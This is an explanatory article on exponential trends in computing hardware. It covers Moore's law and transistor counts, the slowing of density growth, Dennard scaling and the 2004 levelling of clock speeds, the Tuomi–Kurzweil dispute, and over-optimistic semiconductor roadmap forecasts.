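# Exponential trends in computing: which measures kept growing, which levelled off, and what can be forecast from them

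## What does it mean for a measure of computing to grow exponentially?

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage every year. Engineers applied the idea to computing in the 1960s, when they noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Later writers extended it to processor speed, memory and prices, and eventually to information technology as a whole. Forecasts that extend these trends assume that the yearly percentage stays fixed. If it drifts, a forecast for thirty years ahead can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

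The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the broadest claim of this kind in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he wrote that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, replied that this is true only under a very broad definition of "roughly exponential". They agreed that exponential trends are surprisingly common in technology. But when they charted individual measures of computing, they found that the amount of calculation a dollar buys was still rising exponentially, while growth in memory per dollar had slowed and processor clock speed had departed from its old trend in 2004.

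They also doubted that Kurzweil meant the sentence literally, since he had discussed the break in clock speeds. He usually writes about price-performance, the amount of computing that a unit of money buys. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he confined the claim to "basic measures" of price-performance and capacity, which makes it much narrower and more defensible.

### The hardware and its ratings

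A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch. A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wires between them. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, according to Intel figures cited in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002). Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

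A core is the part of a processor that works through one sequence of instructions. The central processing unit (CPU) of a laptop or server usually has several cores, each able to handle varied work. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many similar operations at once and is now the main chip for AI.

Clock frequency is the number of basic cycles a processor performs each second, usually measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of cycles per second. The amount of work done in each cycle varies between processors. Intel's 8088, used in early personal computers, needed an average of 12 cycles to carry out one instruction, while processors in 2002 carried out three or more instructions per cycle, according to Tuomi. The newer processors could therefore carry out about 36 times as many instructions at the same clock frequency.

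For scientific work and AI, the more useful unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done each second. A rating in FLOP/s means little without the number format, which is the number of bits used to represent each number (64, 32, 16, 8 or 4). Using fewer bits allows more operations per second but reduces precision. If each halving of the bits doubles the rate, a manufacturer can quote a figure four times higher by switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, without improving the transistors.

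A processor also has to fetch its numbers from memory. Latency is the delay before data arrives, and bandwidth is the amount that arrives each second. *Memory bandwidth* (2024), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, describes a standard test in which the computer works through very long lists of numbers. In the version with the most arithmetic, each step moves 24 bytes and performs two operations, so running at a billion FLOP/s requires moving 12 billion bytes a second. If memory can't supply data that fast, a faster arithmetic unit won't speed up the test. On most of the machines tested between 1991 and 2009, this version moved data at about the same rate as plain copying, which involves no arithmetic, so memory was limiting the speed.

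### Rates and doubling times

A quantity that starts at *x* and grows at a constant yearly rate *r* reaches *x*(1 + *r*)^*t* after *t* years. Its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*) years. This growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps upward multiply the quantity by equal factors. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so its percentage rate falls as the total rises.

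| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | about 20 years | 1.4-fold |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2-fold |
| 41% | 2 years | 31-fold |
| 60% | 1.5 years | 110-fold |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024-fold |

Every row of this table shows exponential growth. A measure that grows by 3.5% a year fits the definition as well as one that doubles every year, so calling growth exponential doesn't specify how fast it is. Growth can stay exponential and still become disappointingly slow in practice.

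The 60% row corresponds to the popular figure of doubling every 18 months. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) uses that rate to describe several decades of growth in computing power, and puts the total at roughly ten-billion-fold. That is about 33 doublings, which would take 50 years at that pace. Over such long periods, a modest disagreement about the doubling time leads to a very large difference in total growth. Tuomi calculated that after four decades, doubling every year gives a total about 100 million times larger than doubling every three years.

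A price that falls by a fraction *f* each year halves in ln 2 / −ln(1 − *f*) years. A price that falls 41% a year therefore halves in about 16 months, although a quantity that *rises* 41% a year takes two years to double. The times differ because after one year the price is 59% of its old level, so a dollar buys 1/0.59, or 1.69, times as much, a rise of 69%. People who work with these series confuse the percentage fall in price with the percentage rise in what money buys surprisingly often, and the dispute between Tuomi and Kurzweil includes one such error.

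### Size, speed, ratio and total

Measures of computing come in four kinds, and a change in the hardware can move one kind without moving the others.

Measures of size describe a part: the width of a transistor, the number of transistors on a chip, or the number of bytes a memory holds. These measures can change at different rates for the same progress, purely because of geometry. Chips are flat, so four transistors of half the width fit in the space of one. If the number of transistors per square millimetre doubles every two years, their width halves every four years.

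Measures of speed count the clock cycles, instructions or floating-point operations a machine performs each second. Ratios, such as operations per dollar or per watt, come closest to what buyers care about but are the hardest to measure, because a computer bought today differs in many ways from one bought a decade ago. Economists try to separate changes in price from improvements in quality. For computer processors from 1972 to 1984, one study that Tuomi cites found that prices fell 19.2% a year when it estimated the value of each technical characteristic, and 8.5% a year when it followed the prices of unchanged models. At those rates, the price halves in a little over three years and nearly eight years, respectively.

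A total measures all the computing capacity in use in one project, one company or the world. It equals the number of machines multiplied by their average capacity, so buying more machines is enough to make it grow. Suppose a company doubles its stock of identical computers every two years. After a decade its total capacity is 32 times larger, even though the chips haven't improved. If newer machines are also better, and average capacity rises by 20% a year, the total grows about 200-fold over the same decade.

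Measures of computing changed at quite different rates over the decade or so from the mid-1980s. The following figures come from Tuomi, who gathered them from Intel and from economists' price studies. The ten-year factors for prices are calculated from the yearly falls.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on an Intel processor (80386, then Celeron) | 1988–1998 | 27-fold rise |
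| Average clock speed of desktop computers sold in the US | 1986–1995 | a little under 10-fold rise |
| Microprocessor capability per dollar | 1985–1996 | 35% yearly price fall, about 74-fold in ten years |
| Memory-chip capability per dollar | 1986–1996 | 19% yearly price fall, about 8-fold in ten years |

Price tags alone show almost none of this. Unadjusted for quality, the median price of a desktop computer in the US roughly doubled between 1976 and 1990, then returned to about its 1978 level by 1999.

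### The best product and the typical one

Most charts of progress plot each year's record holder. Moore did this in a 1979 article and labelled his curve a limit. Tuomi points out that most of the Intel chips from 1977 and 1978 that Moore plotted beside the curve had between ten and a thousand times fewer components than the limit allowed. Such a curve shows what the industry could make, and buyers may have had something far less advanced.

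A January 2024 post on the Shape of Code blog uses about 2.3 million processor records from computers that run BSD, a family of operating systems. Between 2008 and 2022 the median clock frequency stayed near 2.5 GHz, with a tenth of the machines above 3.5 GHz and a tenth below 1.5 GHz. Only about two thirds of the records included a frequency, and BSD machines may not resemble the far larger number that run Windows or Linux. These limitations seem unlikely to explain the flat median, though, which suggests that clock speeds levelled off in typical machines as well as in the fastest chips.

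Choosing a date for each chip raises a similar problem. Manufacturers first sold 16-kilobit memory chips in 1976, but Tuomi suggests they could be dated to 1983 based on the volumes shipped. At one doubling every two years, those seven years make an 11-fold difference to where the trend line should be. An analyst who dates some chips by their announcement and others by their sales can make uneven growth look steadily exponential without noticing.

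### Tuomi against Kurzweil

In papers of 2002 and 2003, Tuomi, then a visiting researcher at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, criticised claims of exponential growth in computing and remarked that exponential growth in general "usually ends when it starts to matter." He mainly criticised the popular version of Moore's law, in which transistors, processing power or computing per dollar double every 18 months, and argued that no such fixed rate had ever held. From Intel's list of its own processors he calculated that transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, about every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Speed did not grow steadily either, since Intel's ratings in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) stopped rising for about three and a half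 years after 1982.

The transistor figures are his strongest evidence, but his rates may understate growth at the top of Intel's range because he counted every processor the company listed, including cheaper variants.

Tuomi's price evidence is more mixed than he thought. One set of quality-adjusted estimates shows desktop computer prices falling 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi converted these rates into halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months and concluded that the popular 18-month version had no support. But he applied the formula for growth to falling prices. The correct halving times are about 42, 20 and 16 months, so on these estimates computing got cheaper slightly faster in the late 1990s than the popular version claimed. Another economist's estimate for 1995 to 2000, a fall of 17% a year, gives about 45 months, so the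 measurement remains in doubt. Tuomi's central point still holds, because the corrected halving time is not constant either.

Muehlhauser and Rieber report that Kurzweil replied to Tuomi by comparing a quarter-MIPS machine he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars, with a 1,000-MIPS machine he had recently bought for $2,000. Kurzweil wrote that if Tuomi were right, he would have to conclude that these computers had never existed. If "several million" is taken as three million, a dollar bought about six million times as many instructions per second on the newer machine, before adjusting for inflation. That is between 22 and 23 doublings in about 35 years, or one every 19 months.

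According to the *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, the second chapter of Kurzweil's book uses many logarithmic plots to argue that Moore's law is not an anomaly and that many other technologies have followed the same pattern. His claim about computing per dollar has some independent support. Muehlhauser and Rieber could not find the data behind his chart of calculations per $1,000 from 1900 to 2010, so they assembled their own series, adjusted it for inflation, and found that the exponential trend had continued.

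Kurzweil accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology is "flat (i.e., linear)", which Tuomi had not tried to do. Muehlhauser and Rieber attribute the dispute to the word "exponential", which Tuomi used strictly to mean growth at a constant rate and Kurzweil used loosely to mean growth on a very large scale.

Kurzweil and Tuomi can both be right about the same data. Transistor counts rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, an 18,700-fold increase. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, an average of one every two years. Kurzweil can point to the size of the increase and even to the average rate, which matches Moore's law almost exactly. But an average rate can be calculated between any two points, so comparing two computers, however far apart in time, cannot show that the rate was steady between them, and Tuomi's three periods show that it varied.

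The loose sense of "exponential" does little harm when describing the past, but forecasters need the strict sense because their forecasts depend on the doubling time. Another thousandfold increase in transistor counts would take about 18 years if they doubled every 22 months, as they did in the first decade of Tuomi's data, and 45 years if they doubled every 54 months, as in the Pentium families.

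## Do transistors per chip still double every two years?

The largest processors still gain transistors at close to the pace of Moore's law, partly because manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon to make them. The number of transistors that fit in a given area grows more slowly and probably takes three years or more to double. Whether the law still holds therefore depends on whether joined pieces of silicon count as one chip. Moore also gave different rates and reasons in his own forecasts.

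### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965, integrated circuits, or chips, still had to compete on price with components that workers wired together by hand. Moore (1965), who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that adding components to a simple circuit lowers the cost per component, because the silicon and packaging cost about the same as before. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, so beyond a certain size the cost per component rises again. In 1965 it was lowest at about 50 components per circuit.

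Moore's forecast was about the number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component. He estimated that this number had doubled roughly every year, and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum, he had drawn his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964. The line starts with a single transistor in 1959, and sixteen yearly doublings give 65,536 in 1975. Most later versions of Moore's law leave out cost and count only transistors.

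Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that the number of components per chip had kept doubling every year. He split the 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and narrower, more closely spaced lines for about 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". Designers had learned to give more of the surface to working components and less to the wiring and insulation between them.

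Moore thought that cleverness could contribute only another factor of four, because a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, already packed its parts almost as tightly as possible. The other two factors alone give a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling about every 21 months. Moore forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

The new memory failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed it, as Mollick (2006) recounts in *Establishing Moore's Law*. Growth slowed almost at once, so chips had fewer components than Moore had predicted, although he was right about the new rate. Mollick argues that Moore's law is really several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed, and that these revisions made it look like one accurate prediction. Extending the original line from 1975 to 1985 would have predicted 32 times as many components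 as the two-year rate adopted in the 1975 revision.

### From 2,300 transistors to 208 billion

The usual starting point is Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley, Mao and colleagues, 2012) lists it at 2,300 transistors, rounded from Intel's 2,250. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* gives 15 billion for Nvidia's GP100, a GPU from 2016, and 19 billion for AMD's Epyc, a server processor from 2017. Surf Wiki, which copies Wikipedia's list of transistor counts, gives 208 billion for Nvidia's B100 of 2024 and 184 billion for Apple's M3 Ultra of 2025. The doubling times below are calculated from these counts.

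| From | To | Years | Doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | Nvidia B100 | 53 | 26.4 | 2.0 years |
| Nvidia GP100 | Nvidia B100 | 8 | 3.8 | 2.1 years |
| Nvidia GP100 | One of the B100's two pieces of silicon | 8 | 2.8 | 2.9 years |
| AMD Epyc | Apple M3 Ultra | 8 | 3.3 | 2.4 years |

The average doubling time over half a century matches Moore's 1975 forecast almost exactly. The recent figures are less clear, because the B100 and the M3 Ultra each contain two pieces of silicon in one package. Counting each piece as a chip raises Nvidia's doubling time since 2016 from 2.1 years to 2.9. The comparison between AMD and Apple doesn't resolve this, because the Epyc was also a package of four smaller chips.

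A looser definition of a chip would include the Wafer Scale Engine 2 of 2020, which the company Cerebras makes from a whole disc of silicon. It has 2.6 trillion transistors, and ending the series with it would shorten the average doubling time since 1971 to about 20 months.

Fitting a line through many processors avoids relying on just two endpoints. *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an anonymous, machine-run analysis of Wikipedia's table, found that transistor counts doubled every 2.12 years from 1970 to 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.05 to 2.20. For 2017 to 2026 alone, the estimate was 1.87 years, with a wider interval of 1.51 to 2.44.

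In the same analysis, splitting the data at 2009 gave a doubling time of 2.08 years for the earlier period and 2.44 years for the later one, a difference too small to rule out chance. The lack of a clear difference is weak evidence that growth stayed steady, because the interval for the later period, 1.96 to 3.24 years, includes both Moore's rate and a much slower one. The later chips scatter widely around any trend line, probably because the table mixes phone processors, GPUs and server modules that contain several pieces of silicon. Wikipedia's editors also choose which chips to list, so the table isn't a random sample of what manufacturers sold.

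### The MIT processor database

Jonathan Koomey, who has studied computers' energy use for decades, reached a firmer conclusion from a different set of chips. He wrote in October, in *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026), that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". He based this on CPU data from 1975 to 2025, comparing the geometric mean of each year's transistor counts with a line that doubles every two years.

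A geometric mean is an average on a logarithmic scale, so one chip with a very high count has less influence on it. If one processor has a billion transistors and another has 100 billion, their ordinary mean is about 50 billion and their geometric mean is 10 billion. Koomey's series therefore describes a typical CPU in the database. The popular chart in Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2026) plots only the highest count of each year and ends in 2021.

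This difference could explain why Koomey finds a slowdown where others see the old trend continuing. In the late 2010s, Rupp judged that transistor counts were still following their exponential trend, but he was looking at the largest processors. A few very large packages can keep the record growing at the old rate while the typical CPU falls behind. Koomey's chart also leaves out GPUs, where the B100 holds the record.

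MIT released the underlying database of CPUs and GPUs to the public on 17 November 2026, at the Supercomputing 2026 conference. Koomey and Zachary Schmidt had begun collecting CPU data about five years earlier, and later combined their work with that of Neil Thompson's group at MIT (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). The accompanying article on the slowdown was still in peer review at the time of release, but other researchers can now check whether the slowdown also appears with a different choice of chips.

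*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) reports that Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip areas with its seventh generation of Core processors, which left a gap in the CPU record from 2014 to 2017. TechRadar's *Where we stand after 60 years of Moore's Law* reports that Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, suggested in 2023 that transistor counts were doubling every three years. His estimate is more credible because he had long defended Moore's law and had reason to claim a faster pace.

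### Density, area and the number of pieces

A processor's transistor count is its density (transistors per square millimetre) multiplied by the area of each piece of silicon and the number of pieces in the package. We can separate these factors for Nvidia's GPUs. The GP100 has an area of 610 square millimetres. Each half of the B100 is about 858 square millimetres, the largest area a manufacturer can print in one exposure. The first column of the table below restates Moore's 1975 analysis, and the second applies the same method to the two GPUs.

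| Source of growth | 1959–1975 | 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Density | about 3,200-fold | about 5-fold |
| Area of each piece | about 20-fold | about 1.4-fold |
| Pieces per package | no change | 2-fold |
| Transistors in total | about 65,000-fold | about 14-fold |

A fivefold increase in eight years means that density doubled about every three and a half years. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) agrees with this estimate, putting the doubling time of density at more than three years. Density had grown much faster before. DonanımHaber's *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası*, an article on a Turkish technology site, gives about 50% a year for logic between 1998 and 2010, which is a doubling every 1.7 years, and reports a marked slowdown since then. (Logic is the part of a chip that calculates, as opposed to the part that stores data.)

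*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* concluded that smaller transistors alone could not keep pace with Moore's law. Larger chips made up some of the difference for a time, and by 2019 the largest GPUs had been growing in area for years.

The way manufacturers print circuits limits the area of a chip. A lithography machine shines light onto a patterned plate, the mask, and lenses or mirrors project a reduced image of the pattern onto a disc of silicon, the wafer. The machine exposes one rectangle, moves the wafer and exposes the next. Each rectangle, called the exposure field, measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres on standard machines, because the optics can't keep a larger image sharp enough. The newest and most precise machines halve the field to 26 by 16.5 millimetres.

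To make a chip larger than one exposure field, a manufacturer has to connect several fields. Nvidia joins two separately printed pieces of 104 billion transistors each so closely that they work as one processor. Cerebras leaves 84 fields together on the wafer and wires each to its neighbours.

Both methods raise the transistor count without shrinking the transistors. A package with twice as many pieces uses about twice as much silicon and, at the same speed and voltage, needs about twice as much power and cooling. Doubling the density instead fits twice as many transistors into the same area of silicon. Joining pieces can keep raising the count for a long time, but it has less of the economic effect that made Moore's original forecast important.

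### What "2 nm" means

Manufacturers name each generation of their production process after a length in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. *45-year CPU evolution* (2018) explains that this length originally referred to the transistor's channel, the path through which current flows when the transistor is on. Each generation used to reduce lengths to about 0.7 of their previous value, which doubled transistor density.

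Transistors later changed shape, and different parts of a chip began to shrink at different rates, so no single length could describe a generation. Chipmakers still reduced the number in each new generation's name. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production of its "2 nm" process in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Money.bg's *Половин век чиповете се подчиняваха на Закона на Мур за чиповете*. The most tightly packed wires on chips of this class repeat about every 24 to 26 nm.

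Future process names will be even further from any real dimension. DonanımHaber describes a roadmap from the Belgian research centre imec, which runs from today's processes to one below "0.2 nm" in 2046. If these names were lengths, going from 2 nm to 0.2 nm would multiply density by 100. The planned reduction in wire spacing, to between 12 and 16 nm, would multiply it by about 3.2. According to the article, density could increase ten- to twelvefold in total, but only if engineers also stack transistors on top of one another and redesign circuits to suit the new process. If they achieve all of that by 2046, density would double about every six years.

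### Why memory cells shrink more slowly than logic

Even a correct figure for logic density overstates how much a whole processor shrinks, because much of the processor's area is SRAM, its fast on-chip memory, which shrinks less than logic. An SRAM cell stores one bit and usually has six transistors. Four form a loop that holds the bit, and the other two connect the loop to the wires that read and write it.

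TSMC's smallest SRAM (memory) cell shrank from 0.027 square micrometres in its 7 nm generation to 0.021 in its 5 nm generation, but stayed at 0.021 in N3E, the company's main version of 3 nm. TSMC advertised about 60% more logic density for N3E than for its 5 nm process. By these figures, a 5 nm design that is half logic and half SRAM by area would shrink by about 19% when moved to N3E, raising its overall density by only 23%.

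Logic has more room for improvement than SRAM because its layout varies. Designers can use fewer of the thin silicon fins that carry current in each transistor, run fewer wires across each block of logic and move connections to places where they take up less space. SRAM designers made most of these savings long ago, because a processor repeats the same cell hundreds of millions of times, which multiplies any wasted space. In 1975, Moore expected all circuits to reach a point where clever design could save little more space, and the SRAM cell is now close to it.

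Random variation is another obstacle. The six transistors in a cell have to be balanced so that the loop holds its bit but still lets the processor write a new one. A few misplaced atoms affect a smaller transistor more. A chip has so many cells that designers have to leave a margin for the very worst of them, which limits how far the cell can shrink.

### How a forecast became a target

Transistor counts doubled at a regular pace for fifty years partly because the industry planned around Moore's law, though no physical law required the doubling. Research on a new generation of chips takes years, as Mollick points out, so companies have to decide early what their future products will need. They used Moore's law to set production goals, and meeting those goals made the law look more reliable.

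Shared plans strengthened this effect. To introduce a new generation, a chip manufacturer needs lithography machines, chemicals and design software from other companies, all ready at about the same time. From the early 1990s the American industry published roadmaps that listed what each future generation would require and when. Any supplier that missed a date risked losing its customers to one that met it. Companies in Europe and Asia joined the effort later in the 1990s, and the last edition of the international roadmap appeared in 2016.

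A target can coordinate investment without making the technical problems easier, and meeting this one took steadily more effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as it had in the early 1970s.

The economists measured research effort by dividing the research spending of the main chip companies and their equipment suppliers by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. They measured the result of this research by Moore's law, which they treated as a steady growth rate of about 35% a year, compounded continuously. Because effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, they concluded that research productivity had fallen by about 7% a year.

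Their measure of effort is rough because company research budgets also pay for product design, which does little to make transistors smaller, and it's hard to know whether the share spent on design has changed. They also assume steady growth, which probably leads them to understate the fall in productivity, since density growth had already slowed by the end of their period. Neither problem seems large enough to account for an 18-fold increase.

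If progress is proportional to research effort, as the economists assume, an industry with the research staff of the early 1970s would have needed about 36 years to double the number of transistors on a chip by 2014. The steady growth in transistor counts depended on research effort that doubled roughly every ten years. A forecast that extends this growth assumes that companies will keep doubling their research effort every ten years or faster.

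## Why did clock speeds stop rising, and what happened to single programs?

Intel's first microprocessor ran at up to 740 kHz in 1971, and the company's fastest desktop processor passed 3 GHz in 2002. That is a 4,000-fold rise, or a doubling about every 2.6 years. In the two decades after 2004, the maximum clock speed rose by only about half. Transistors kept shrinking and could still switch faster, but processors already produced as much heat as affordable cooling could remove. Programs that run on a single core have continued to speed up, though much more slowly than before. Extra cores speed up a program only where programmers can split its work among them.

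### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every part of a transistor in proportion. Current flows through a transistor's channel when there is enough voltage on its gate, an electrode above the channel, separated from it by a thin layer of insulation. If engineers divide every length, including the thickness of the insulation, by a factor *k*, and divide the supply voltage by *k* as well, the electric field stays the same because it is voltage divided by distance. The smaller transistor therefore behaves like the larger one.

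The gate's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulation, so it falls by a factor of *k*²/*k*, or *k*. A transistor's delay is the time the current takes to move the charge, which is capacitance × voltage / current. Voltage and current also fall by a factor of *k*, so the delay does too, and the clock can run *k* times as fast.

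Switching takes power because each switch charges or discharges this capacitance:

switching power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Activity is the share of clock cycles in which the transistor switches. If it stays the same, power per transistor is multiplied by 1/*k* × 1/*k*² × *k* = 1/*k*². The transistor's area also shrinks by a factor of *k*², so power per unit of area stays constant.

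| Quantity | If voltage falls by *k* | If voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/*k* | 1/*k* |
| Clock frequency | *k* | *k* |
| Power per transistor | 1/*k*² | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | *k*² | *k*² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | *k*² |

*k* was traditionally about 1.4 for each generation of chips. With Dennard scaling, a chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors and run 40% faster without getting hotter. If the voltage stayed fixed, the same improvements would double the chip's power consumption.

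### How clock speeds outran the transistors

Manufacturers never followed Dennard's scaling rules exactly. They kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, because other components used the same voltage, and then lowered it more slowly than they shrank the transistors. From Intel's 80386 of 1985 to the Pentium 4, transistor lengths fell 16-fold but voltage fell only about fourfold. Clock frequency rose about 200-fold, whereas Dennard scaling predicts a 16-fold rise.

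Most of the additional speed came from pipelining. A pipelined processor divides the work on each instruction into stages, like an assembly line, and each instruction moves forward one stage per clock cycle. The cycle has to be long enough for the slowest stage, so stages that do less work allow a faster clock. The 80386 had a two-stage pipeline, and the last main version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30 stages.

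Clock frequency had doubled with each generation, and Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, attributed a factor of 1.4 to smaller transistors and another 1.4 to doing less in each pipeline stage. He considered the second source nearly exhausted. Storing results between stages takes roughly as long as the delay of two or three logic gates, and this time doesn't shrink when the stages get shorter. He put the practical minimum for a clock cycle at 14 to 16 gate delays and concluded that frequency could no longer double every generation.

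This would have slowed the growth of clock speeds to about 17% a year, the rate at which transistors themselves were getting faster, but power consumption stopped it almost completely. According to the formula above, the changes between the 80386 and the Pentium 4 should have raised power per unit of area about 200-fold. Designers kept the rise to about 32-fold, partly by stopping the clock in idle circuits, but those savings levelled off.

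### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, so engineers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold or accept a slower transistor.

But a transistor that is off still leaks a little current, because some electrons have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier in the channel. Leakage rises exponentially as the barrier gets lower. At room temperature, it grows tenfold each time the threshold voltage drops by a fixed amount, which is at least 60 millivolts. That minimum depends on temperature and fundamental constants, so shrinking the transistor doesn't change it.

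According to Kahng's figures, the industry planned at the time to cut the supply voltage of fast processors from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 in 2016. The threshold voltage would fall from 0.19 volts to 0.003, at which a transistor hardly turns off at all, and leakage per micrometre of transistor width would rise a thousandfold.

Manufacturers therefore stopped lowering the threshold, and supply voltage stalled at around one volt. From then on, each generation followed the right-hand column of the table, where more transistors and a faster clock both add heat. By 2007 the maximum power of leading processors had levelled off at about 120 watts, because more powerful cooling cost too much for ordinary computers.

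In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas and Jayhawk, its planned successors to the Pentium 4 line. Its next main design had a much shorter pipeline and a lower clock frequency, but did more work per cycle. Enthusiasts have since run desktop processors at more than 9 GHz by cooling them with liquid helium, which supports the view that heat limits clock speed more than the transistors do.

### Clock speeds since 2004

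Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz at the end of 2004. The top desktop processors that AMD and Intel introduced in 2024, still current at the start of 2026, both reach at most 5.7 GHz. Clock speeds therefore grew about 2% a year, compared with 33% a year between 1985 and 2002. Even this overstates the growth, because the Pentium 4 could run at 3.8 GHz continuously, while recent processors reach 5.7 GHz only in short bursts on one or two cores.

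IBM's mainframes have more expensive cooling than desktop computers, but their clock speeds have also levelled off. The company sold processors running at 5.5 GHz in both 2012 and 2025. Server processors with many cores run at lower clock speeds. AMD's 192-core server processor of 2024 has a base frequency of 2.25 GHz, lower than the clock speed of a good desktop computer in 2002.

Clock frequency rose from 25 MHz in 1985 to 3 GHz in 2002 (Thompson, 2020). Thompson calculated that the same growth would have produced a processor of about 270 GHz by 2018. The real processor he compared it with had six cores running at 4 GHz.

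### The roadmap forecast and Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* includes a chart of clock speeds with a line that runs to 2016. According to his source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed*, the values up to 1999 came from a study of personal computers, and those from 2001 to 2016 came from the 2002 update of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's shared plan. More than a quarter of the period on the chart was still in the future when the book appeared.

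The 2002 update fell between the full editions of 2001 and 2003. The 2001 edition, as Kahng presented it, projected a clock speed of 28.8 GHz for 2016. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) raised this to 39.7 GHz and added a projection of 53.2 GHz for 2018. Updates between editions usually made only small changes, so the 2016 value on Kurzweil's chart was probably close to 29 GHz. The last column below gives the maximum frequency, including short bursts, of a leading Intel desktop processor from each year.

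| Year | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | Intel desktop processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 4.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 9.3 GHz | 3.0 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 15.1 GHz | 3.6 GHz |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 23.0 GHz | 4.0 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 39.7 GHz | 4.2 GHz |

The forecasts were nearly right for 2004 and about seven to nine times too high for 2016. Muehlhauser and Rieber noted in 2014 that the line on Kurzweil's chart was already known to be wrong.

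Expectations for clock speeds rose just before the trend ended. The 1999 roadmap forecast 4.15 GHz for 2005, according to Design & Reuse, and the next two editions both forecast about 5.2 GHz. In February 2002, when the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 2.2 GHz, The New York Times' *The Increase in Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* described an Intel test circuit that had reached 10 GHz at room temperature.

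A small circuit running at 10 GHz is weak evidence that a whole processor could do the same, because the silicon around the small circuit can carry its heat away. The roadmap had a similar weakness, because until 2006 it calculated clock frequency from the time a signal takes to pass through a chain of 12 simple gates. Gropp's *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling* quotes a report on supercomputers that discusses this method. According to the report, the forecasts described the transistors fairly well, but design limits would force real processors to run at about a tenth of the forecast clock speed.

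The roadmap's own tables were enough to reveal the problem. The 2003 edition planned for clocks to become 4.2 times as fast between 2003 and 2009, while supply voltage fell only from 1.2 to 1.0 volts. It also planned for processors to stay the same size but hold four times as many transistors, each with roughly half the capacitance. If the same share of transistors switches in each cycle, these changes multiply switching power by 5.8. But the edition allowed maximum power to rise only 1.4-fold, from 149 to 210 watts. Designers would have had to find another fourfold saving in power within six years.

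The 2003 edition moved the date for fast processors running at half a volt from 2013 to some time after 2018. That delay should have lowered the clock speed forecast, but the forecast for 2016 rose by 38%.

The roadmap can be partly defended. ITRS noted that companies often treated its figures as targets to beat, and Kahng listed the tension between "requirement" and "prediction" among the project's difficulties. The roadmap also marked requirements with no known solution, which engineers called "red bricks", so its readers could know that 28.8 GHz depended on inventions nobody had made yet. Kurzweil's chart, however, showed the targets as a continuation of the line of past measurements.

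One of the roadmap's scenarios, from 2000, came much closer. In this scenario, included in Kahng's slides, designers found no improvements other than shorter transistors. Clock frequency would double every four years until 2005 and every six years after that, reaching 4.8 GHz in 2014. Intel's leading desktop processor reached 4.4 GHz that year. But the scenario also had frequency at only 1.2 GHz in 2003, when the Pentium 4 was already above 3 GHz, so its accuracy for 2014 was mostly luck.

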